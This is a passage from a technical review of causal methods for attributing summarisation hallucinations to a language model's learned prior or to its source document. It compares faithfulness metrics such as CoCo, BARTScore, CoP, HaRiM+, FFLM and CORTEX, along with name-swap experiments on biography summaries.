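The meaning of the missing cell is unclear. If removing the prior means resetting the network to random parameters, the network can't read the article either, so the cell is close to zero and the interaction grows from 0.10 to 0.50. A value like 0.40 makes more sense for a crude program that copies names from the article without having learned any language.

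The word "UCI" in the summary about the mountain biker is probably a case of strong interaction, because the model needed both its training and the article to predict it. E_X would attribute most of the word's probability to the article.

The order made a practical difference in visual question answering. RUBi, an earlier system, trains with a question-only network and discards it before testing. Niu and colleagues show that this amounts to measuring the effect of the combined knowledge with the question's direct influence removed (0.40 in the table). Their own method keeps that influence in place (0.50). Switching RUBi to their order raised its accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 47.1% to 54.7%.

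In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to intervening on two factors in a working model. Inside each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, they separate the contribution of image tokens from that of text tokens. They define the effect of each route as the change in a score, such as a word's log-probability, when only that route is turned off. Applied to the table, this would give 0.50 for the source and 0.40 for the prior. These sum to 0.90 rather than the total of 0.80 because both include the interaction. This double counting matters little for choosing which heads to suppress, which is their purpose. But the text route carries the prompt and the words generated so far, and the prior learned in training is in the parameters of both routes, so turning off the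 text route does not isolate the prior's effect.

### Choosing what to measure

In the graph, Y is a summary, so researchers must turn summaries into numbers before they can subtract one from another. Xie and colleagues use the probability of words already in the summary. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) points out that causal questions about language models usually concern a property of the whole text, such as a politically progressive tone, rather than single tokens. For hallucination, a researcher could generate many summaries and count how many give the minister's age.

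The two choices can give different results, because the source affects each word partly through the words before it. A run without the source keeps those earlier words fixed, so it measures the source's controlled direct effect on the next word. For "Khan" after "Labour's Sadiq", that effect was about zero. The article may well have led the model to write "Sadiq", and so indirectly caused "Khan", but the word-by-word comparison excludes this indirect effect.

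The size of an effect also depends on the scale used to measure it. Pearl defines effects as differences but allows ratios. Suppose the source raises one word's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 and another's from 0.50 to 0.52. The difference is 0.02 for both, but the log ratio, the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, is 0.69 for the first word and 0.04 for the second. The last column of the table uses odds, the probability of the word divided by the probability of anything else.

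| Without source | With source | Difference | Log ratio | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

Differences are easy to interpret as changes in how often the model would write the word, and they keep very rare words from dominating an average. The log ratio can be large for such words, as in the last row, where the model would almost never write the word in either run. But when the prior already makes a word nearly certain, both the difference and the log ratio stay small, however clearly the source supports the word. In the third row, only the log odds change much.

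Changing the scale can even reverse the interaction. In the example with four cells, replace the zero with a blind guess of 0.00002. The source alone then multiplies the probability by 20,000 and the prior alone by 15,000. Together they multiply it by 40,000, far less than the product of the two factors, 300 million, which would put the probability above 1. So the source and the prior strengthen each other's effects when these are measured as differences, but weaken them when they are measured as ratios. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the general rule that the presence and size of an interaction depend on the scale, and that an interaction need not have a causal meaning.

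Log odds between two named continuations are preferable partly because prior odds and evidence multiply under Bayes' rule, as in the factory example. Their logarithms therefore add, and the effect of each is the same whichever is changed first. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports a related result for activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a network into another. Most of the effects add up when measured in logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Probabilities, by contrast, exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

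Logarithms only remove the interaction if the prior has the same weight in both runs, and it may not. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied a simple prior, the overall frequency of each token in general text. They found that a single direction in a model's output layer encodes it, and they wrote the model's prediction as

P(token | context) ∝ frequency(token)^λ × evidence from the context

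where λ is the weight of the prior. If λ is 1, this is ordinary Bayes. In Llama models λ was high at the start of a Wikipedia passage and fell as the text accumulated. In one of these models it stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, and in another it jumped back up when they spliced in a different article partway through. For Llama-3.1-70B it fell below zero, which means that the model was suppressing common words.

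A language prior here also depends on the words so far, so it is much richer than word frequency. If its weight behaves similarly, a no-source run will overstate the prior's share in the normal run. For example, if adding the source cut the weight from 1 to 0.5, prior odds of 20 to 1 would become about 4.5 to 1 in the normal run, but the no-source run would still show 20 to 1.

### What "no source" should mean

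Every effect is relative to the reference value x*, which can be chosen in several ways. Xie and colleagues warn that the obvious choice, an empty document, can make a summariser assign almost zero probability to every word of the summary, because it was never trained on empty documents. In the earlier example, if the no-source probability fell from 0.30 to 0.01 for that reason, E_X would rise from 0.50 to 0.79 and the prior would seem to have almost no effect. Xie and colleagues therefore mask the relevant parts of the article instead.

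Masked inputs are also unfamiliar to models. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes image classifiers that chose the wrong class when researchers hid any small part of an image. The classifiers seemed to be responding to the pattern of the mask. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a model correctly labelled "tumor", but relabelled "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They list three existing types of remedy: filling the gap with realistic content, retraining the model on masked inputs, and redesigning the network. They propose a small correction to the model's outputs instead, which they also tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing words in medical exam questions with a placeholder.

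That correction would be hard to use on a summariser. The number of parameters in its full form is roughly the square of the number of possible answers, which is 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. It is also trained to make predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. A no-source run deliberately hides the information that matters, so the correction might remove part of the difference the researcher wants to measure.

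Noise is another option, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares it with swapping in other tokens. On a task where the model had to supply the right name, adding noise to the internal representation of one earlier token cut the name's average probability from 0.481 to 0.129. Swapping has the advantage of keeping the prompt ordinary text, but it measures the effect of one source relative to another. Replacing an article about a trial with one about another trial changes only the details, while replacing it with a football report changes the topic as well. Comparing the two effects could help separate the topic-dependent prior that Chae and colleagues proposed from the use of the article's details.

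In Counterfactual VQA, the choice of reference mattered as much as the subtraction. The base model, with no subtraction, had an accuracy of 38.5%. Subtraction raised this to 55.1% when the reference was the uniform guess, but accuracy was only 38.1% when Niu and colleagues used the frequencies of answers in the training data, and 27.5% when they used constants that the system learned freely for each answer.

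For current chat models, it also matters whether the prompt mentions that the source is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 correctly answered about 44% of the questions in a microscopy benchmark without any images, compared with 61.5% with them. When the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the comparison.

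Running a model without the source gives different estimates of what it can do from text alone, depending on whether the prompt says the source is missing. Removing the source silently seems the better comparison for hallucination, because announcing the removal changes the instructions as well as the source. With silent removal, though, some correct answers may come from benchmark questions that the model saw in training.

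A weak result without the source can also come from the model's training. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that training with more context can improve performance when useful context is available but worsen it when context is absent or misleading. The proposed explanation is that a model that can usually look things up needs to store less in its parameters. A low no-source probability then measures how poorly the model performs without a source, which may differ from how much the prior contributes when the source is present.

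### Which parts are experiments

Running a model with a source and then without it is a true experiment. The researcher controls the input, holds the output words fixed and measures their probabilities, so no hidden common cause can explain the difference. Ruling out a common cause this way doesn't require the causal graph. E_X is specific to the model, the substitute for the source and the scale of measurement.

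The measured effect may not describe the model that wrote the summary. Xie and colleagues use a separate summariser as the scoring model because the writing model's own probabilities could be biased in favour of what it wrote. This is sensible for judging a summary, but if a scoring model would have predicted "green leaves" without the article, that doesn't establish why another model wrote the phrase.

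Inferring the prior's effect from the source's also requires assuming that the prior has the same weight in both runs, that the interaction is small or belongs with the source, and that the substitute input didn't disturb the model in some other way. Treating E_X as a measure of faithfulness further assumes that the source supports the words that depend on it. The summary that said Charlotte Dujardin was retiring, when it was the horse that was retiring, is a counterexample. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a vision model's responses with and without the image, and treats the comparison as a behavioural proxy because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image.

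Testing the prior directly would require changing the training. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) does this on a small scale with artificial languages. It generates sets of training texts that are forced to have a chosen property, trains a new model on each set and measures how well the model learned. Forcing the property differs from selecting texts that happen to have it, because the selected texts may also come from different languages.

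An equivalent experiment for summaries would train two models on texts that differ only in whether leaves are usually green or usually red, then give both models the article about red maples. The difference in how often they write "green leaves" would be an effect of the prior with the source present, which Xie and colleagues' subtraction can't measure. This experiment would also avoid the problem of k*, since it changes one part of the prior and leaves the model able to read. Repeating pretraining for every such question would be very expensive, but fine-tuning two copies of an existing summariser would not.

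## CoCo: scoring a summary by removing its source

Xie and colleagues derived their subtraction, the probability with the source minus the probability without it, to score summaries. They call the metric CoCo, short for Counterfactual Consistency. It needs no human-written reference summary and no training on labelled errors. They assume that a word that depends on the source is more likely to be faithful than one the model would have predicted anyway, so a higher score should mean a more faithful summary.

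### Computing the score

CoCo takes an article, a summary of it and a scoring model, usually BART fine-tuned on news summaries. It has four steps.

1. A part-of-speech tagger picks out the summary's key tokens, such as nouns and verbs.
2. The program masks the passages of the article that relate to those tokens, which produces a single masked copy.
3. The scoring model runs once with the article and once with the masked copy. Both times, the program feeds in the existing summary one token at a time and records the probability of each key token.
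4. The program subtracts the second probability from the first for each key token and averages the differences.

For n key tokens, with x for the article and x′ for the masked copy, the score is

CoCo = (1/n) Σ [P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − P(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

where the sum covers only the key tokens. It can range from −1 to 1.

Function words such as "of" stay in the summary because the model needs them as context, but they don't count towards the average. They usually have such high probabilities that they would dominate the average. A researcher can also choose key tokens for a particular task, such as disease names in radiology reports.

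Xie and colleagues tried four sizes of mask. One of their examples is the summary "Researchers have identified a gene that appears to curb coffee consumption," for an article reporting that people with a variation in a gene called PDSS2 tend to drink fewer cups of coffee. A token mask hides only the related words in the article, such as "gene" and "coffee". A span mask hides five tokens in a row with the related word in the middle, roughly "in a gene called PDSS2". A sentence mask hides the whole sentence, and a document mask the whole article.

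If the mask is too small, the model can guess the hidden words. After "fewer cups of", the hidden word is almost certainly "coffee", so masking it may hardly lower the probability of "coffee" in the summary, and a faithful word gets a low score. If the mask is too large, the input no longer resembles anything the model saw in training. With an empty document, the second probability can be close to zero for every word, so CoCo becomes little more than the average probability with the article.

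Another of the paper's examples gives scores for single words. The article begins with Tiger Woods saying he is ready to compete for a fifth Masters title, after practising at Augusta National on Monday. The summary is "The American completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday."

| Word | Probability difference |
|---|---|
| American | 0.0251 |
| Augusta | 0.4115 |
| Monday | 0.6346 |

If these were the only key tokens, the summary would score 0.36, or 0.52 without "American". Woods is American, so the word is factual, but it is unfaithful because the article never gives his nationality. CoCo gives a low score here, as a measure of faithfulness should.

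### Agreement with human ratings

Xie and colleagues tested CoCo on three sets of summaries that people had rated for faithfulness. QAGS-CNN/DM has 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, all by one older summariser. QAGS-XSUM has 239 summaries that BART wrote for XSum articles. The third set, taken from SummEval, has 1,200 summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, with three expert ratings per summary. The table gives Pearson correlations with the ratings, multiplied by 100, so 100 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

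| Metric | QAGS-CNN/DM | QAGS-XSUM | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo, token mask | 55.79 | 19.02 | 42.67 |
| CoCo, span mask | 57.28 | 18.71 | 43.57 |
| CoCo, sentence mask | 58.84 | 24.08 | 42.04 |
| CoCo, document mask | 55.27 | 19.57 | 41.18 |
| Best earlier metric | 49.18 | 20.04 | 38.02 |

The best earlier metric on QAGS-CNN/DM is QuestEval, which generates questions and checks whether the article and the summary give the same answers. In each of the other two columns, the best is a different version of FFCI, which measures how similar the summary is to sentences of the article.

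CoCo's lead is clear on QAGS-CNN/DM and smaller on SummEval. On QAGS-XSUM only the sentence mask beats the best earlier metric, and that lead could well be due to chance, because its correlation of 24, measured on 239 summaries, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 36. At that correlation, the score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 35% on QAGS-CNN/DM.

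The choice of scoring model makes only a modest difference. With sentence masks, four different models gave correlations of 53 to 59 on QAGS-CNN/DM and 18 to 24 on QAGS-XSUM. The highest QAGS-XSUM figure came from BART, which had also generated the summaries. Xie and colleagues recommend a scoring model independent of the one that generated the summaries, but on this dataset they used a BART model fine-tuned on XSum. Their best result there may therefore depend partly on the similarity between the two models.

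### Whether the subtraction helps

Comparing CoCo with the first half of its formula, the probability with the article, would show whether removing the source is what makes CoCo work, but Xie and colleagues don't report this. Comparing CoCo with BARTScore, another metric from 2021, comes close. BARTScore averages the log probabilities that BART gives to all the summary's words when it has the article, and it doesn't run BART again without the article.

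*CoP* (She, Geng and colleagues, 2022) reports correlations for both metrics. BARTScore's is well above CoCo's on QAGS-CNN/DM (71.43 against 58.84) but slightly lower on QAGS-XSUM (22.65 against 24.08). The CoCo figures match Xie and colleagues' to two decimal places, so She and colleagues probably copied them instead of running CoCo again.

*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) reports a rerun in which CoCo with sentence masks scored 68 on QAGS-CNN/DM, 16 on QAGS-XSUM and 39 on SummEval. BARTScore, using BART fine-tuned on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, scored 73, 19 and 35. CoCo with span masks scored 22 on QAGS-XSUM, better than with sentence masks, which reverses the original order. The paper found no statistically significant differences between CoCo, BARTScore and its own metric, which it attributes to the small number of rated summaries.

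The most revealing independent test comes from *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers made minimal edits to human-written summaries to introduce one new error in each, producing 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. For example, in a summary of an article about football clubs that needed more homegrown players, a worker changed "homegrown" to "foreign". Ma and colleagues prescribed the type of error for 693 pairs and let the workers choose it for the other 196.

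| Measure | CoCo | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly, prescribed errors | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, free errors | 84.7% | 93.4% |
| ROC AUC, prescribed errors | 56.4% | 60.1% |
| ROC AUC, free errors | 54.5% | 57.4% |

CoCo usually gave the edited summary a lower score than its original. But someone checking a summary doesn't normally have a corrected copy to compare it with, so ROC AUC is a more realistic measure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, possibly about a different article. Guessing gives 50%, so CoCo can barely detect whether a summary on its own contains an error.

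The averaging probably explains much of the gap. If a summary has 20 key tokens and an error lowers one token's difference from 0.6 to zero, the score falls by only 0.03. That drop is enough to rank a pair, but two faithful summaries of different articles can easily differ by more. QAFactEval, a metric that checks answers to questions, ranked fewer of the prescribed pairs correctly (84.0%) but had a much higher ROC AUC (71.5%).

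So BARTScore, with a single run, matches or beats CoCo on most of these tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction, because BARTScore also differs from CoCo in using logarithms and counting every word. Still, it leaves little reason to treat CoCo's correlations as evidence that subtracting the prior improves the measurement.

Disagreements of this kind are common among faithfulness metrics. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey of published test results, including Xie and colleagues', reports that a metric can perform very differently from one dataset to another. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) finds no clear best metric even within a single subject area.

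### What a difference leaves out

A small difference can mean that a word was likely in both runs or unlikely in both. CoCo scores these cases alike, although only the first suggests that the prior could have supplied the word. The table applies the subtraction to three words from the London mayoral summary discussed earlier, using Xu and Durrett's probabilities. Xie and colleagues give only the difference for "American", so its two probabilities are invented to match.

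| Word | With article | Without article | Difference | Log of probability with article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| mayoral | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.55 | −0.58 |
| Khan | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| American | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.025 | −3.35 |

"Khan" is correct and supported by the article, yet it gets a lower difference than the unsupported "American". In the last column, which BARTScore averages, "American" scores far below the rest. This may partly explain why BARTScore does so well. A very low probability for a word when the scoring model is given the article is a warning sign, whatever the model would have predicted without it.

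Xie and colleagues say "American" scores low because the decoder probably hallucinated it with the help of its language prior. The score doesn't support that explanation over others. Only "The" comes before "American" in the summary, and hundreds of words could follow it, so the prior can hardly have made "American" very likely. With the invented probabilities, the article makes the word three and a half times as likely. The name Tiger Woods could have triggered the model's stored knowledge about him, much as the article about the mountain biker led BART to write "UCI".

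Errors can also score well when they depend on the source. In an example from She and colleagues, a summary says Uganda went out of the Africa Cup of Nations after a goalless draw with Uganda. The article does mention Uganda, so hiding the sentence that mentions it could make the wrong "Uganda" less likely and give that word a high difference. CoCo scored this summary above a faithful one about a man missing "in the republic of Ireland in the republic of Ireland". The repeated words are easy to predict from their first appearance, with or without the article. The reported scores are −2.87 and −4.45, which Xie and colleagues' formula can't produce, so She and colleagues must have used another version of CoCo, perhaps one with logarithms. Two selected examples also don't establish how often this happens.

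### Later metrics built on changes in probability

She and colleagues proposed CoP partly because a masked article is not fluent, so the scoring model's preference for fluent text still affects the result, and because it is hard to decide which words to mask. CoP instead keeps the article intact in both runs and, in the second, adds the summary to the input before the article. Seeing a word in advance should raise its probability sharply if the article doesn't support it, but make little difference if it does. CoP measures the increase in log probability, and a large increase suggests an error.

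CoP reached a correlation of 73.02 on QAGS-CNN/DM and 26.63 on QAGS-XSUM, higher than both CoCo and BARTScore. However, it no longer estimates what the model would predict without the source. When the summary is in the input, the model can copy it. If it copied perfectly, every probability in the second run would be 1 and every log probability would be 0, so CoP would reduce to BARTScore with the sign reversed. The copying is imperfect in practice, but it may explain why CoP's lead on QAGS-CNN/DM is under two points.

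Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, kept the no-source run but changed how it enters the score. They adapted a penalty that other researchers had used in training to stop a decoder from relying too much on its own previous words. For each token, with p for the probability with the article and q for the probability without it, the penalty is

(1 − p) × (1 − (p − q))

The second factor grows when the prior gives the word a higher probability than the model does with the article in view. The first factor shrinks the whole penalty when the model is confident in the word with the article in view. "Khan" therefore gets a penalty of only 0.01, while "American" gets 0.94. This fixes the problem with correct but predictable words. HaRiM+ takes the average log probability that BARTScore uses and subtracts seven times the average penalty.

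The gain over BARTScore was small. Son and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how often two rankings agree on which of two summaries is better. Tau rose from 0.470 to 0.478 on QAGS-CNN/DM and from 0.197 to 0.251 on SummEval's ratings of factual consistency, but barely changed on two sets of XSum summaries.

Son and colleagues used an empty document for the no-source run, despite Xie and colleagues' warning about it. To check this choice, they recomputed the penalty with a separate language model in place of BART's empty run, and the two versions correlated at 0.997. Some of that agreement is automatic because both versions use the same p. If q were always close to zero, the penalty would be about (1 − p)², which depends only on the run with the article. Son and colleagues report that q makes a real contribution.

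One of their examples shows a more serious weakness. They scored five summaries of an article about Manchester City's defeat by Crystal Palace.

| Summary | HaRiM+ score |
|---|---|
| BART's own summary | 3.70 |
| Human-written summary | 1.72 |
| Human summary with the wrong player named | 1.56 |
| Human summary with a false "not" added | 1.53 |
| Unfaithful summary by an older system | 1.03 |

The scores put the three human versions in the right order, but inserting an error lowers the score by less than 0.2 points, while being written by BART raises it by nearly 2. Yet BART's summary is unfaithful, because it puts Yaya Toure on the bench when according to the article he got City back into the game with 12 minutes left. Son and colleagues acknowledge that metrics of this type favour text resembling what the scoring model would write, which is awkward for a method meant to remove the influence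 of a model's prior.

Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, combined three changes in probability into a metric called FFLM. The first is the difference in the summary's probability with and without the article. The second is how much the summary raises the probability of the article. The third is CoP's comparison, with its sign reversed so that higher means more faithful. FFLM uses logarithms and gives extra weight to tokens with a high probability in the ordinary run. The probabilities come from LLaMA-7B, a general pretrained model, with no fine-tuning on summaries.

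Jia and colleagues also tested the parts separately, which comes closest to testing CoCo's basic idea alone. The table shows each part's Pearson correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. FRANK is another collection of rated summaries.

| Terms used | FRANK-CNN/DM | QAGS-CNN/DM | SummEval | FRANK-XSUM | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With article minus without | 32.0 | 11.9 | 24.9 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
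| CoP's comparison | 59.9 | 74.3 | 54.8 | 24.7 | 19.4 |
| Both of these | 61.0 | 68.1 | 54.4 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| All three (FFLM) | 62.2 | 72.3 | 56.3 | 27.0 | 28.3 |

On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the difference between runs with and without the article predicts faithfulness poorly, and adding it to CoP's comparison lowers the correlation on QAGS-CNN/DM. On XSum, it does about as well as CoP's comparison, and the two together do clearly better than either alone. XSum summaries more often contain additions, and in a separate analysis by type of error, the comparisons with a no-source run did best on content that can't be verified from the article. This fits the view that the prior mainly fills gaps. It also suggests that CoCo's idea is somewhat useful for finding additions, even if it is a poor general measure of faithfulness.

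The logarithms matter on XSum too. Without them, FFLM's correlation on QAGS-XSUM fell from 28.3 to 11.5, although it rose slightly on SummEval. Some of BARTScore's advantage over CoCo may therefore come from its logarithmic scale and not from leaving out the second run.

Dong, Xie and colleagues later applied a similar subtraction while the model writes, in a system called CoFactSum, instead of scoring finished summaries.

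### Why agreement with ratings doesn't identify the cause

Even a perfect correlation with human ratings wouldn't show that a language prior caused the errors. In Ma and colleagues' test, people inserted every error by hand, so no model's prior produced any of them. CoCo still gave the altered summary a lower score in about nine out of ten pairs with prescribed errors, so it was detecting something other than how the errors arose. Its score doesn't show how an error arose in a model-written summary either because, as noted earlier, the scoring model's probabilities don't show why a different model wrote a word.

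Copying is another possible explanation for the correlations. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, measured the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. On SummEval, this measure correlated with human ratings about as well as DAE, a metric trained to detect unfaithful text, and better than FactCC, another trained metric. Both metrics also correlated more strongly with copying than with the ratings (0.76 versus 0.38 for DAE).

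Durmus and colleagues then used the metrics to rank pairs of summarisation systems. DAE chose the more faithful system in 80% of all pairs. When they compared only systems that were faithful without copying much, the figure fell to 38%, below the 50% expected by chance.

They didn't test CoCo, but it probably shares some of this weakness. A copied word tends to have a high probability with the full article and a much lower one when its source sentence is hidden. A word in a faithful paraphrase is one of several that would fit, so its probability may be only 0.3 even with the full article, and hiding the sentence can lower it by at most 0.3. Son and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On QAGS-CNN/DM, the share of four-word sequences in a summary that don't appear in the article had a Kendall correlation of 0.392 with human ratings, not far below BARTScore's 0.470. On XSum, where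 summaries copy little, the correlation was close to zero.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tests for another shortcut by adding "the document discusses" to summaries. The phrase contains no facts, so it shouldn't change a summary's score, but it would probably lower the CoCo score. "Document" and "discusses" would count as key tokens, and hiding parts of the article would hardly change their probabilities, so they would lower the average.

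### Current detectors and judges

Researchers still compare runs with and without the source, but they have moved away from simply subtracting probabilities. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) checks answers from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and answers from them. An open model processes the answer once with the documents and once without. For each token, CORTEX takes the difference between the two runs' internal representations, which are long lists of numbers from the model's last layer. A small classifier trained on human-labelled errors uses this difference to decide whether the token is unsupported. Because the open model only checks the text, the answer can come from a closed model.

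CORTEX also deals with correct words that are easy to predict from earlier ones. In "Sadiq Khan", the article affects "Khan" mostly through "Sadiq". For each token, CORTEX averages the changes in the earlier answer tokens, weighted by the model's attention to each, and subtracts this average from the token's own change. The classifier receives both the token's own change and the difference, so it can learn to recognise words that the article supports through earlier words. A final step smooths the scores, because human annotators usually mark whole phrases.

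Furumai and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. They report average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about equal to the share of unsupported tokens for random guessing. With Qwen3-8B, scoring each token by its own change gave 0.473. Accounting for earlier words raised this to 0.534, and smoothing raised it to 0.594. The best competing method reached 0.458. A method that trains a classifier on a single run with the documents reached 0.418, so comparing two runs seems to help, though the methods differ in other ways.

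Plain token probability worked very well on the older summaries but did no better than chance here, with an average precision of 0.050 and a ROC AUC slightly below 50%. One possible reason is that once a model has begun an invented passage, each further word is easy to predict from the previous ones.

These gains depend on labelled training data, which CoCo doesn't need. The classifier can also use anything in the representations that correlates with the labels, so its output predicts where people would mark an error rather than estimating the source's causal effect. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single run and divides each token's probability among seven contributors, including the retrieved text, the question and the earlier tokens.

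The main alternative is to give a strong language model the source and the summary and ask it to judge whether the source supports the summary. In 2023, Jia and colleagues compared FFLM with published results for ChatGPT as a judge. FFLM correlated more strongly with human ratings on FRANK-CNN/DM (62.2 against 50.0) and SummEval (56.3 against 49.0). ChatGPT did better on FRANK-XSUM (34.0 against 27.0), where the summaries copy less of the source's wording.

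That comparison is weak evidence about judges from 2025 and 2026, which are far more capable models. Furumai and colleagues didn't include a prompted judge among their five competing methods either, so their results don't settle the matter. Jia and colleagues' other tests suggest that judges probably perform better now. When they prompted three 7-billion-parameter models to act as judges, the best correlation on any dataset was about 19, far below ChatGPT's results, so more capable models appear to be much better judges. FFLM improved when they replaced a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion one, but not consistently when they moved to 13 billion.

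A judge also avoids the problem with "Khan", because it can find the name in the article no matter how predictable it is. But its verdict doesn't show what the writing model would have predicted without the article, so a better judge can't replace the no-source run as a test of the prior.

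## Changing the source to see whether the output follows

A no-source run shows what a model predicts without an article, but a summariser normally has one. Researchers can also keep the source, change one name or fact in it, and let the model write its own output. The input is still ordinary text, with no masks or empty documents to disrupt the model's predictions.

Some experiments change a fact in the source but keep whatever might trigger the prior, such as the question or the topic. The output should change to match, and if it doesn't, the model may be repeating what it learned in training. Other experiments keep the fact but change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the person the fact is about. The output should still give the same fact, and if it gives a different one, the change caused the error.

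Changing the name comes close to measuring the prior's effect while the source is present, which Xie and colleagues' subtraction can't do. It compares two associations the model already has, such as those with French and Japanese names, so it doesn't require training a second model.

### Swapped names in biographies

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, gave BART an article about Jung Lee, a French writer born in Paris. BART's summary called Lee one of South Korea's best-known writers. To find out whether names cause such errors, they collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people from fifteen countries. Each paragraph gives the person's nationality. They replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country and changed nothing else. BART and PEGASUS, both fine-tuned on XSum,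 then summarised the edited paragraphs. A summary counted as an error if it gave the nationality of the new name's owner instead of the one in the paragraph.

One paragraph describes Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who was French 100 metre champion five times. When the name was changed to Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that the athlete was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother, although the paragraph doesn't mention Japan.

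| Origin of the inserted name | Errors by BART | Errors by PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 2.83% | 0.62% |
| Africa | 3.66% | 1.60% |
| Europe | 13.08% | 1.37% |
| Asia | 27.10% | 4.57% |

PEGASUS probably makes fewer errors because it copies more. The passages it copies from the article average 8.5 tokens, compared with 2.0 for BART. A model that copies "former athlete from France" doesn't need to generate a nationality itself. Even so, PEGASUS makes the most errors with Asian names.

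The rest of each paragraph also supports the stated nationality. Richard's paragraph still lists French titles after the swap, so the new name has to outweigh several pieces of evidence to cause the error. This makes the result more convincing than if the name had been the only clue.

The error rate depends on the biography as well as the name. French names led to errors in 5% of summaries of American biographies but 51% of summaries of Japanese ones. European names overall led to errors in 21% of summaries of Asian or African biographies and 6% of summaries of American or European ones. BART may process biographies set in Asia less well, or a European name may stand out more in them. Ladhak and colleagues don't test either explanation.

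BART was probably pretrained on these Wikipedia pages, so its errors might have come from memorised text about the real Tsukahara instead of from his Japanese-sounding name. Ladhak and colleagues therefore repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The error rate was 26% for Chinese names, 32% for Vietnamese, 4% for German and 2% for French. They conclude that memorisation doesn't explain the errors.

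That seems right for the Asian names but not for the European ones. The original results average about 16% for Chinese names, 33% for Vietnamese, 12% for German and 18% for French. The European rates fell steeply when the names no longer belonged to people with Wikipedia pages, which suggests that many of those errors came from stored knowledge about particular people. In both cases the nationality came from training, since the paragraph gave a different one.

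### From the name back to pretraining

Since the experiment changed only the name, the name caused the change in nationality. Ladhak and colleagues also argue that the name has this effect because of associations learned in pretraining, but their evidence for this is correlational.

They had each model, before fine-tuning, complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of". Pretrained BART ranked the right country first for 71% of Asian names, 55% of European, 35% of African and 14% of American ones. They then compared the order of the countries on this test with their order by error rate in the summaries. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS. It was 0.91 and 0.94 for versions of BART fine-tuned on two other news datasets, although those versions made fewer errors overall.

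With only fifteen countries, other differences between them could produce the same pattern. Ladhak and colleagues point out that Korean and Vietnamese are each associated mainly with one country, while Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania. Some names may also be easier to recognise from their spelling. A name that is easy to connect with one country in the pretraining text is probably also easy to connect with it in the fine-tuning data, so the correlation can't separate the effects of the two stages.

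Ladhak and colleagues changed BART's fine-tuning, though nobody changed its pretraining. Adapter tuning, which trains only small modules inserted into the network, cut BART's overall error rate from 12.87% to 6.71%, with little loss of quality and no increase in copying. Training only the decoder's last layer cut it to 4.55%, but that model copied more and wrote worse summaries. With both methods, Asian names still caused the most errors, followed by European names.

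The model trained with adapters, which kept all its pretrained parameters, made about half as many errors as the fully fine-tuned model, whose training overwrote some of them. If pretrained associations alone caused the errors, the adapter model should have made at least as many. Full fine-tuning on XSum apparently adds errors, perhaps because XSum's own summaries contain unsupported details. Most plausibly, pretraining largely determines which names lead to errors, and fine-tuning determines how often they do.

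The pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, repeated the test with their own BART summariser, also fine-tuned on XSum. It made errors with 13.41% of Asian names and 0.84% of American ones, less than half the earlier rates. Flan-T5, which was trained more broadly to follow instructions, made errors with 2.39% and 0.03%.

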